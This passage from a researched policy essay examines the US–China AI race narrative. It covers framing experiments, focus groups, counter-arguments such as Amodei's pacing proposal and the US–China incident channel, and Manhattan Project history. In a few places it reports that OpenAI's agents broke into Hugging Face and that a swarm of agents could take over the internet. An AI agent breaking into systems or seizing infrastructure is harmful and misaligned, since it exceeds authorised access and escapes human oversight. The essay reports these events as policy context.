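Zhang and Dafoe had no group that read a neutral text, so they could measure only how much support a warning restored, not how much the race narrative had reduced it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 70% of people who read a neutral text about AI support compulsory safety tests, compared with 60% of those who read about a race with China and 66% of those who read about the race and then a warning. The race narrative would have reduced support by 10 points and the warning would have restored six. Without the neutral group, only the second effect could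 be measured. Zhang and Dafoe's study is therefore better evidence about counter-messages than about the narrative itself, and it suggests that one short counter-message has a small effect at best.

### Later experiments on China and rivalry

No published experiment seems to have tested whether reading the AI race narrative changes Americans' views on safety rules, compared with reading about AI without the race. The closest studies look at other policies or other countries.

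In *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*, Lee, Larsen and Wu (2025) reminded some Chinese internet users of the competition with America over AI, or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. These users became more willing to share their personal data with private companies, and more likely to think that Chinese AI companies needed such data to compete. The effect was strongest among men and university graduates, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign of nationalism. What people say about sharing data often differs from what they do. Still, this is some of the only experimental evidence that talk of an AI race can be self-fulfilling, since it suggests that such talk can make Chinese citizens more willing to help Chinese companies.

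Yeung and Xu's *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States* tested how Americans respond to real warnings about China from the Biden and Trump administrations. The warnings raised support for an assertive foreign policy among both Democrats and Republicans, whichever party the messenger came from. This makes it unlikely that Zhang and Dafoe's nationalist message failed because Americans ignore warnings about China. But the study did not cover AI or safety rules, and a voter who wants a tougher line on China may still want domestic AI models to be tested.

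Experiments on autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision, resemble race arguments more closely. The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* reports a lecture by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who had found that Americans were more likely to support such weapons if they heard that other countries were developing them or that the weapons would protect American troops. A critic objected in Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016) that Horowitz's survey had prompted people to assume that the weapons would protect troops and work better than the alternatives. Answers to such questions show what people would accept if those claims were true, but campaigners against the weapons dispute the claims.

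A later study, Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*, tested how people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China responded to information about the risk of hitting the wrong targets, and to whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Information about risk affected opinion in similar ways in all four countries, while the enemy's identity made no significant difference. That is mildly encouraging for people who want to answer the race narrative by talking about accidents. However, the study was about using weapons in a conflict, and people may think differently about building them before a rival does.

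Counter-messages about cooperation may be less persuasive. Schweinberger (2022) ran parallel experiments in the United States and China and found evidence that worries about unequal gains make people more critical of economic cooperation, especially in the country that is losing ground. Telling Americans that both countries would benefit from working together could therefore make them wonder whether China would benefit more. Hostile American policy may also make the Chinese public less willing to cooperate. *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (2023) describes three experiments in which Chinese citizens who learned of American protectionism became less supportive of trade. Parallel experiments on technology cooperation gave similar results.

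Factual information can even backfire. *Can Evidence Based Information Shift Preferences Towards Trade Policy* found that Americans became more protectionist after being told, between 2018 and 2022, about research showing that trade creates jobs in productive industries and lowers prices. The paper suggests that the information reminded people of worries they already had about jobs and China, particularly if they weren't paying much attention. A counter-message that opens by denying that China is racing towards superintelligence might backfire in a similar way, because readers in a hurry may remember only China and superintelligence.

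Two studies may provide more direct evidence. In *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, Zhang and Zu presented a pilot study in 2025 on whether people want their government to restrict technology from rival countries. The pilot had only 199 American participants, but they planned to survey 2,200 people each in the United States and China. In *One Schema, Two Verdicts*, Cheng (2026) is using social media data and experiments to study how an AI system's national origin affects what people think of it.

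### Warnings about AI itself

Many opponents of racing would rather talk about the dangers of AI than about China, but some critics worry that warnings of human extinction distract people from existing harms, such as biased decisions and lost jobs. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. People who read about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe, but they remained just as worried about present harms, which concerned them more to begin with. Campaigners on the two kinds of danger are therefore not necessarily competing for the public's attention.

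Counter-messages may do better to start with present harms, though. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose in response to messages about personal matters such as jobs, relationships and mental health. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI, so they have a practical reason to find out which messages work, but also an interest in finding that some do.

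Neither study measured whether people wanted to give up a lead over China, which is different from becoming more worried about AI. An experiment on AI and the environment shows how much beliefs and policy views can differ. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, divided 2,142 Americans into five groups. Two groups read that AI could save energy, two read that it used a lot of energy, and a control group read nothing. In each pair, one group's text came from a scientist and the other's from a journalist.

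The texts had a large effect on what people believed about AI's environmental impact. On a scale from −100 to 100, the control group rated this impact about 9 on average. The favourable texts raised the rating by about 21 points and the unfavourable ones lowered it by 29. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies changed much less. From a baseline of 42 on a similar scale, it rose by five points among people who read the unfavourable texts. The favourable texts lowered it by four points, which was not statistically significant. It hardly mattered whether the texts came from a scientist or a journalist.

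A message about the AI race may run into the same problem. Someone could come to believe that racing is dangerous and still want America to race because they dislike China or distrust regulators. Brodeur and colleagues also gave each person only one side of the argument, while voters in a real campaign would hear both.

### What the focus groups heard

In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played scripts about AI to groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt. The firm's summary, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), doesn't name any sponsor of the tests.

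In the first round, the script used warnings from the heads of AI companies to argue that AI could cause a catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Many participants had never heard of the incident and were horrified, and they no longer saw talk of catastrophe as fearmongering.

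Conservatives worried more than liberals about China getting hold of chips and using them against America. Some conservative men feared that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would bind China, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement. Their position fits the game between two states described earlier, in which restraint makes sense only if the rival is likely to hold back too. A credible way to check what China is doing might persuade people who hold this view more than another frightening story would.

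This is weak evidence. Engagious didn't assign people to scripts at random, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds, for example by replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. The summary gives no numbers, so "most" of the worried men could mean three out of four. The safety script also called for stronger export controls on chips, which would appeal to people who want to beat China. According to Engagious, the opposing script promised better health, cheaper food and patient AI tutors, and participants found these promises unconvincing. The firm doesn't report testing the race narrative as the opposing case, so participants may have preferred the safety script because the alternative was weak.

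### What happens when messages compete

Political scientists have learned more about rival frames from other issues. Until the 2000s, most framing experiments showed each person only one side. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman showed some people both. One of their experiments asked whether a hate group should be allowed to hold a rally. Some people read an argument about free speech, some read one about public safety, and some read both. Two strong opposing arguments tended to cancel out, leaving people closer to the opinions their own values suggested. A strong argument usually beat a weak one, even when people read the weak one more often. Chong and Druckman judged strength beforehand by asking other people which arguments they found persuasive.

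In politics, however, the two sides rarely speak at the same time. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman separated the arguments by days or weeks. Many people sided with whichever argument they had heard last, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who had formed a firm opinion when they heard the first argument tended to keep it. Druckman, Fein and Leeper found in *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability* (2012) that early frames also lasted longer when people could choose what to read next, because they looked for material they already agreed with.

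Because the effect of a message fades, the side that keeps repeating its message has an advantage. Suppose a message shifts opinion by four percentage points, and half of the remaining effect disappears each week. Three weeks after a single message, only half a point is left. If the other side sends an equally strong message every week, its effect grows from four points to six, then seven, and levels off near eight. Repetition probably works less well in practice, because the tenth message is rarely as persuasive as the first. But the example shows why one newspaper article would struggle against years of speeches and advertisements about China.

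The AI experiments provide little evidence about whether the effects of messages last. Half the people in Zhang and Dafoe's survey finished the questionnaire within 13 minutes, so the study measured a message's effect almost immediately after they read it. The effect was small enough that it might have vanished by the following week.

It may not be too late for opponents of the race narrative to persuade some voters. A third of Americans told Pew they didn't know which country was ahead in AI, so many people probably haven't formed firm views and might respond to a good argument. Those who have followed the issue since 2017 will be harder to persuade.

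### From voters to officials

Officials are among those who have followed it longest. Researchers often study the public instead because officials are hard to recruit, and this is sometimes reasonable. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a study of trust in military AI, cites work by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer to argue that the public is often a good stand-in for elites, particularly when there is no reason to expect the two groups' preferences to differ.

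An experiment that shifts voters' opinions by a few points may show almost nothing about what would change minds on the National Security Council. A security adviser may have already heard the race argument many times and seen classified reports that voters never see. The adviser would also take the blame if China pulled ahead, while a voter who underestimated China would not.

Voters can also influence officials without persuading them, by threatening to vote them out. The polls help opponents of racing less here than they seem to, because a senator can vote against stricter rules, even knowing that most voters want them, if few of those voters would change sides over the issue. The Human Artistry Campaign calls AI a "vote-moving issue", but it was trying to persuade politicians. Schiff's study of Congress's tweets found no clear sign that the public led legislators on competition with China,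 at least up to 2019. Older Americans, who are the most likely to vote, also care most about leading in AI. According to Pew Research Center, 56% of people aged 65 and over call it extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30.

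## Counter-arguments aimed at officials, and what became of them

Voters rarely force officials to act on AI, so opponents of an AI race have also tried to persuade officials directly. They have offered several other ways to think about AI, each meant to counter a different part of the race narrative.

### A contest nobody can win

An early counter-argument, *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* (Pascal and Hwang, 2019), appeared in Foreign Policy in December 2019 and called the arms race frame "both wrong and counterproductive". Pascal was a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, and Hwang had led Google's public policy work on AI. They asked what countries were supposed to be racing toward, since machine learning is a set of tools for tasks as different as recognising objects in photographs and composing symphonies. They also wanted more attention for a proposal from Eric Schmidt's AI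 commission for official talks with China and Russia on military AI, including its use in nuclear command and control.

Pascal and Hwang argued that AI competition has no finish line, but they still treated it as a rivalry. They called American leadership "imperative", so an official could agree with the whole article and still back chip controls and a bigger defence budget. They also argued that AI was not a strategic weapon, because for the foreseeable future it would probably improve existing weapons only incrementally. That was a reasonable view in 2019, but an argument against racing that relies on AI being weak gets less convincing as AI improves. By 2026, the Treasury secretary had called bank chiefs to an urgent meeting because of a single model's hacking ability.

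In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The article probably contributed little to this, since the commission had raised the idea of talks in a report to Congress a month before the article appeared.

Other opponents of racing compare AI with electricity, a general-purpose technology that spread through whole economies. They use the comparison to dispute the idea of a permanent winner, since no country won a race to electricity and its use in one country did not stop others from adopting it. Chinese policy is closer to this view than American policy because it emphasizes adoption. But anyone who expects an intelligence explosion will reject the comparison, because they expect AI to design better AI, and electricity could not improve itself.

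Martha Lane Fox, a British peer and internet entrepreneur, disputes the claim that safety rules hold a country back. Her example, quoted in Computer Weekly, is aviation, where decades of testing, regulation and shared learning have made flying the safest way to travel without stopping innovation. Aviation is an imperfect guide to AI, because airlines have a strong commercial reason to want safety when an unsafe airliner kills its own passengers. An AI model that helps somebody make a weapon mostly harms people who never bought it, so its developer may lose few customers.

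Lane Fox's essay is part of a collection that Cambridge's AI & Geopolitics Project published in June 2026. The project's director, Verity Harding, who was DeepMind's first global head of policy, accepts that countries will compete over AI. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy, she objects to the arms race frame because it encourages nationalism and sidelines middle powers such as Britain. Lawrence Freedman, emeritus professor of war studies at King's College London, argues that domestic pressures can lock states into a competition as firmly as foreign threats do. If Freedman is right, proof that China is holding back would not by itself slow Washington, because contractors, investors and politicians would still have their own reasons to race.

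The essays don't all support the same conclusion. Kono Taro, a former Japanese foreign minister, warns that middle powers can lose influence if they grow complacent about new technology, and a minister could easily read that warning as a reason to speed up. Nothing in American or Chinese policy since June clearly comes from the collection.

Two other counter-arguments have got closer to people in power: that AI endangers both countries, and that the leading companies should slow down together.

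| Counter-frame | Advocates | What it attacks | Nearest thing in policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition, not an arms race | Pascal and Hwang, Harding | The finish line | The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons |
| AI is like electricity | Supporters of wide adoption | The permanent winner | China's AI+ Initiative |
| Regulation is a strength | Lane Fox, Abiri | The cost of safety rules | State AI safety laws |
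| Shared danger | Bernie Sanders, Max Tegmark | The idea that one side's loss is the other's gain | The US-China dialogue of 2026 |
| Pacing | Dario Amodei | The idea that slowing down means losing | Outside auditors under the White House accord |

The last column shows only that a policy resembles the frame. China's leaders had economic reasons for the AI+ Initiative, for example, and state legislators may have cared more about preventing accidents than about making their AI companies competitive.

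### Two Chinese scientists on Capitol Hill

On 29 April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders held a livestreamed panel at the Capitol on the danger AI poses to humanity. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026), two of the four speakers joined from China. They were Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance. The other two were Tegmark and the AI researcher David Krueger. All four thought prominent warnings, such as Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, were not overstated. Xue called the US-China race an "inaccurate narrative" and said the two countries shared an interest in safety research.

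Critics of Sanders's event mostly objected to the Chinese scientists he invited. Fox News' *Bernie Sanders' plans to schmooze with top Beijing AI experts ignites backlash* quoted Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman, who pointed out that Beijing had just blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of the AI startup Manus. Harrigan accused Sanders of wanting to give China "a seat at the table" while it shut American companies out. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, respected Sanders's concerns about AI but opposed discussing them with the Chinese Communist Party. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the investor Marc Andreessen also criticised the event. According to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026), Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, leading scientists from the two countries could do the same.

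Sanders was a poor messenger for mutual restraint, which made the critics' job easier. A month earlier, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed banning new AI data centres until Congress passed wider rules for AI. The ban would have slowed America down whatever China did. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, called it "idiocy" and warned that it would give China an edge. Sanders kept trying, and in September *Scoop* reported that he was about to hold a briefing on AI's dangers for senators of both parties (Curi, 2026).

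### From a criticised panel to an official channel

Five months after criticising the panel, Bessent was preparing official talks with China on some of the same dangers. When Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September 2026, they agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Bessent had concentrated on the channel in the preparatory meetings, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he suggested the two governments might discuss AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

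Neither country gains if a terrorist group gets a biological weapon, so Trump could agree to discuss that risk while still trying to win the AI race. He told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He also refused to open up American technology to China, because he thought America was ahead by at least a year. Xi was more cautious and spoke of a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

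The Sanders panel did not put AI on the summit's agenda, since Sanders said that evening that Trump and Xi were already expected to discuss AI safety. Other events seem a more likely cause. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Bessent's first topic fairly describes that incident. American and Chinese officials had also discussed AI during trade talks shortly before the summit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called those exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive", but China Daily is a state newspaper and would be likely to describe them favorably.

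The agreement left most of the details open. The White House gave no date for the channel to start working, and InfoCom notes that it did not say which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. The White House had promised another exchange by November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took this to mean the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, after which Trump announced "joint guardrails". A hotline could still be valuable in an emergency, but it would not slow either country down, so it is compatible with a race.

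Other governments tried a broader agreement. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web, the signers promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Paris Call may still affect the race through the American companies that signed it, but it does not give American officials the assurance about China that they say they need.

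### Amodei's change of mind

In January 2026 Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He would accept only a "slight moderation", which he thought democracies could manage if they kept chips away from their rivals. In September, however, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies had to slow down, for two reasons. AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since about the summer. The Hugging Face break-in had also convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

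He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He now believed an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and that governments try to coordinate with China.

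Amodei rejected the claim that slowing down means losing, but he kept much of the rest of the race narrative. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he did not want American companies to slow down alone if Chinese laboratories could keep advancing. He wanted tighter chip controls and action against distillation, and argued that a wider American lead over the next three to five years would leave more room to negotiate. He suggested that the two sides could start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and perhaps later agree on a "speed limit" for AI that improves itself. Aschenbrenner also wanted America to get ahead first and bargain afterwards.

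Amodei's competitors came to support his position within days. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would let in evaluators too, and Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also supported a slower pace, according to The Indian Express article *Should frontier AI development slow down?* David Sacks questioned Amodei's motives.

Neither government accepted the proposal. Trump refused because he wanted to win. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's Global Times called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. Amodei had included the chip controls partly to reassure Americans that they would keep their lead during a slowdown. The controls failed to win over Trump, and they gave Beijing a good reason to see the proposal as hostile.

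Anthropic did act on its own. On 30 November, Amodei announced in a second essay that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 others to follow. Amodei described these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. One company's pause has a limited effect when its smaller-scale research continues and its competitors keep training.

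Critics disagreed about what was wrong with Amodei's plan. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believed Amodei was sincere but noted that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei had compared the evaluators in his plan to the supervisors inside banks. Karpf answered that banks tolerate supervisors because the government requires them, and expected evaluators to eventually apply for better-paid jobs at the companies they were checking. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* criticised Amodei's wider strategy for excluding other countries and called for a United Nations process on how to verify compliance.

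Amodei partly answers Karpf in the second essay. He concedes that self-regulation is not enough and asks for a law that would let regulators block dangerous models. The law would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports much of this but observes that the laboratories have not given evaluators all the access they promised. Mowshowitz also wants Amodei to say plainly whether he would favour a pause by everyone, including China.

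Amodei's essay may have influenced policy in one respect. Under the White House accord signed 17 days after it appeared, six companies agreed to hire outside auditors, which resembles the first step he proposed. But the Hugging Face break-in had already given officials a reason to want auditors, so the accord is weak evidence that he persuaded them.

### Two ways to misfire

A writer who denies that there is a race usually has to describe it. "Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race" puts AI and "arms race" together in its title, and a busy official may remember the association better than the denial. Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, points out a subtler problem, which is that many critics say America and China are competing at different things but still present a contest between two countries. Turbov analysed 1,041 policy documents from bodies such as the African Union and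 the G20, and argues that the wider world is converging on similar priorities for AI, including accountability and data protection. Harding's preferred analogy, the space race, has the same weakness because it also describes a race between two countries.

No experiment has shown that denying the AI race backfires, though the trade study in which reassuring facts made Americans more protectionist suggests that it could. Advocates can sometimes avoid this risk by starting with a practical question, such as whom to call in Beijing if an AI agent attacks a bank. But they can't always leave the race out. An official worried about China will want to know what happens if China cheats, and is unlikely to trust an advocate who avoids the subject.

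A warning can also backfire by making AI sound so powerful that officials want to have it first. Amodei recognised the problem in January, when he called AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation would find it hard to restrain. Yet The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* found that an essay he published that June portrayed AI as a strategic weapon. His September warning has a similar weakness, because a system that could take over the internet sounds like a weapon, rather than a disaster, to someone who thinks America could control it.

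In the two-state game described earlier, where winning alone was worth 4, a state facing a restrained rival should hold back if the chance of disaster, *p*, is above about 7%. Suppose a warning convinces officials that winning is worth 8. Racing alone is then worth 8(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 8 − 18*p*, which falls below the 3 from mutual restraint only when *p* is above about 28%. The warning would have to raise their estimate of the danger a great deal to offset its effect on how much they value winning.

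Trump calls AI "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. Safety researchers use "superintelligence" for a technology that might escape human control, so his usage shows that officials can adopt the language of power without the fear that often goes with it. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the White House said that Xi had agreed to use the term too, but China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

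### What would count as success

What officials do is better evidence of a counter-argument's influence than a published essay, a full hearing room or officials repeating the counter-frame. Trump can speak of "joint guardrails" and still refuse to slow down. The evidence would be stronger if an official heard the counter-argument and then, without another good reason, gave up something that proponents of the race narrative want to keep. For example, Trump accepting a binding rule because China had accepted it too would be much stronger evidence than another declaration. Some successes would be almost impossible to see, because officials may quietly decide against a crash programme and leave no public record.

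The incident channel is a more modest test. It would be an achievement if the two governments named people to answer the calls, agreed on which incidents to report, and then reported one that embarrassed them. The channel would also have to outlast the leaders who created it. President Biden's AI safety order was a success for people worried about the technology, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

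## What the history of the Manhattan Project says about the analogy

In 1944 and 1945, a few Manhattan Project scientists asked officials to hold back on the atomic bomb. Their arguments were similar to those now made against an AI race, and they did not persuade the officials. People who want a Manhattan Project for AI usually admire the original for its speed, and the historical record supports them on that point. There is less support for the idea that the United States was racing Germany, which decided against a full-scale effort before most of the American bomb factories existed.

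### The fear that started the project

The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. The philosopher Toby Ord recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) that by the end of April 1939, German officials had held a secret meeting on fission and started a project in the war office. That August, Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, wrote to warn President Roosevelt.

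At first nobody knew whether a bomb was practical. In 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin estimated that a bomb would need 44 tons of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium that is very hard to separate. Early in 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees working in Birmingham, put the figure at a pound or two. Their estimate was far too low, since the Hiroshima bomb held 64 kilograms of enriched uranium. But the University of Birmingham's *Hiroshima and Nagasaki* credits their memorandum with overturning the belief that nobody could build a bomb.

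Arthur Compton, who ran the American programme's laboratory in Chicago, argued in a June 1942 memo to Vannevar Bush, the head of wartime research, that if refugees in Birmingham could work this out, so could physicists in Germany. If the Germans knew what the Americans knew, he wrote, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943." Compton had no intelligence about German work, and the argument suited him because he wanted the American programme to speed up. But his fear was reasonable, because the two countries were then at about the same stage.

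That summer the Americans moved from research to production. The Germans did not, because they judged that a bomb would come too late for the war and take too much labour and material from other weapons. By the end of 1942, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, they had decided that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, though they continued their research. They also thought the Americans were very unlikely to succeed. Each side assumed that the other's experts would reach the same conclusion as its own, and both were wrong.

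### What the Americans knew, and when

Ord is surprised that the Americans and British spied so little on the German programme, since fear of it was a main reason for starting their own. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, did not appoint an intelligence group to study the German work until late 1943. The British had better sources, including Paul Rosbaud, a chemist at a German scientific publisher. By the end of 1943 they had concluded that the Germans were not making progress toward a bomb, because the movements of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading physicist, were too easy to follow and there was no sign of the industrial plants a bomb would require.

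In January 1944 Groves wrote to the British field marshal John Dill that he agreed a German weapon was unlikely. But he would not rule it out until somebody had explained away the reports that Germany had enough raw material.

Such evidence settles the question slowly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose Groves had initially thought there was a 50% chance that Germany had a serious bomb project. If it had none, a search would find nothing 90% of the time. If it had a well-hidden one, a search would still find nothing 30% of the time. One unsuccessful search would lower his estimate to 25%, and a second, independent one to 10%. A general who thought a 10% chance of Hitler getting the bomb was unacceptable would carry on, and almost nothing short of occupying Germany would change his mind.

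Officials began talking about the race differently before they were certain. In February 1944, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told a few members of Congress that "we are probably in a race with the enemy." That June, he told some of the same people that they "had been in a serious race" early on. The project's workforce peaked that month at about 125,000.

Groves had also created the Alsos mission, a team of scientists and intelligence officers who followed the Allied armies into Europe. They seized documents, questioned scientists and tested river water for radioactivity. In late November 1944 the mission's scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. Groves seems to have had some doubt until the spring of 1945, when the Allies captured the German scientists and their materials.

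Preston (2017) holds that the Allies learned only shortly before Germany surrendered that there was no threat. They were not certain until then, but they had good evidence more than a year earlier. Critics of the project can make the opposite mistake. The Common Dreams opinion article *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* says correctly that the German threat had largely subsided by the time the project gathered momentum, but nobody in Washington could have known that in 1942.

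### Why the work went on

The United States was still at war with Japan. Bush had told Roosevelt in June 1943 that the programme's emphasis would shift if they had Japan in mind rather than Germany. The early advocates had wanted a bomb to deter a German one, and Japan had no serious bomb programme to deter. In an essay for the Federation of American Scientists, *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013), the historian Alex Wellerstein calls this shift from deterrence to use "mission creep". He writes that people on the project came to assume, mostly without question, that the first bombs were meant to be used. The main argument for using them was that an invasion of Japan would kill more people, and that argument did not depend on there having been a race.

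Some officials also worried about the money. In 1945 Szilard went to see James Byrnes, who would soon become secretary of state. Szilard recalled Byrnes saying that "Congress would want to know what we had got for the money spent." Ord calls this a terrible reason to drop a bomb and attributes it to vanity, a wish to win votes, or the sunk cost fallacy (continuing with something because of what has already been spent on it). But this is the recollection of a man who opposed Byrnes, and it can't show how much the argument influenced President Truman.

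Past spending can keep a project going even if nobody commits that fallacy. Suppose a bomb costs $2 billion and the government has already spent $1.5 billion. Finishing makes sense if the bomb is worth more than the remaining $500 million, even if it isn't worth the full $2 billion. About half of the spending on the bomb came in 1944, so by the time Goudsmit reported in November, stopping would have saved much less than at the start of the year.

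Some officials also hoped the bomb would strengthen their position against the Soviet Union, particularly over Europe. E-International Relations' *Strategic or Symbolic?* finds that it did not, because the bombings hardly intimidated Soviet leaders and made Stalin more determined to have his own bomb.

Historians still disagree about how much each motive mattered, but fear of a German bomb was clearly more important for starting the project than for finishing it. An AI crash programme could also outlast its original reason. If Washington started one because of China and later learned that China was not racing, the programme would by then have contractors, military plans and a nearly finished product.

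### Three objections from inside

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, left when it became clear in late 1944 that there was no German bomb to race against. He wrote four decades later that "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be," though he may have had other reasons too. The project continued, and he is the only scientist known to have left it on such grounds.

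In June 1945 a group of scientists in Chicago, chaired by the physicist James Franck, urged the government not to use the bomb as a weapon of war. Martin and Halina write in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that the group's Franck Report foresaw much of what followed, including an arms race and great difficulty in agreeing on international control. That month the committee advising on the bomb asked Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer whether a harmless demonstration might make Japan surrender. The four physicists considered many suggestions and reluctantly concluded that none would work.

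On 17 July, the day after the first test explosion, Szilard and 69 others signed a petition to Truman. They asked him not to use the bomb unless Japan had heard the full terms of surrender and refused them, and to consider whether using it would start an arms race. Truman never saw the petition. Ord writes that it went through Byrnes, who opposed it, while other accounts say that Groves, who also opposed it, held it up. The United States bombed Hiroshima 20 days after the petition.

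The objections came late. In 1942 most of these scientists had wanted the government to hurry, and by the summer of 1945 the bomb was ready. The government had also shut them out of policy. When Bush showed Roosevelt the British report on the bomb in 1941, the president left policy to a small political committee, and Bush told the scientists not to discuss it. Secrecy kept them from appealing to the public or to Congress, most of whose members did not know the project existed.

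Better access might not have helped the critics, though. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged both Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, to prevent an arms race. According to Ord, Bohr convinced Roosevelt, but Churchill rejected the idea out of hand. The four physicists who advised on a demonstration also had access, but they could not offer another way to end the war. The critics were asking officials to give up something they wanted in return for safety from an arms race that had not yet begun.

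### The attempt at international control

After Hiroshima the public knew about the bomb, and the scientists' arguments spread quickly. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes what followed. In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission. Byrnes assigned the American policy to Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. Oppenheimer led their technical advisers.

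The Acheson-Lilienthal report, finished that March, proposed an international authority that would control the materials for making bombs and do the dangerous work itself. No country would be allowed to run its own uranium plant, so inspectors would not have to judge whether such a plant was peaceful.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations in June, insisted on changing it so that no country could veto the punishment of a violator. This would have removed the Soviet Union's main protection in a body where the United States had more friends. The United States would also keep its bombs until the controls were working. A few days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban and destroy the bombs first. Each government wanted the other to take the first risk, and the talks had failed by the end of the year.

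Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough reasons for the Baruch Plan to fail. The two governments had conflicting interests around the world, mistrust had been growing since early 1945, and by mid-1946 the American administration had given up whatever hope it had for international control. The plan's failure is therefore weak evidence that international control of AI is impossible. The plan also shows how fast official opinion can move, since a proposal to hand the world's most powerful weapon to an international body became American policy within a year of Hiroshima.

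AI would be harder to control than nuclear weapons in some ways. Zaidi and Dafoe note that private companies are developing AI and that outsiders can verify nuclear work more easily. They also note that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can survive an attack and strike back, while they see no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. In other ways, control may be easier. Writing in 2021, they judged that the great powers knew more about each other and had less directly opposed interests than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946.

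### Why the bomb was not treated as a threat to everyone

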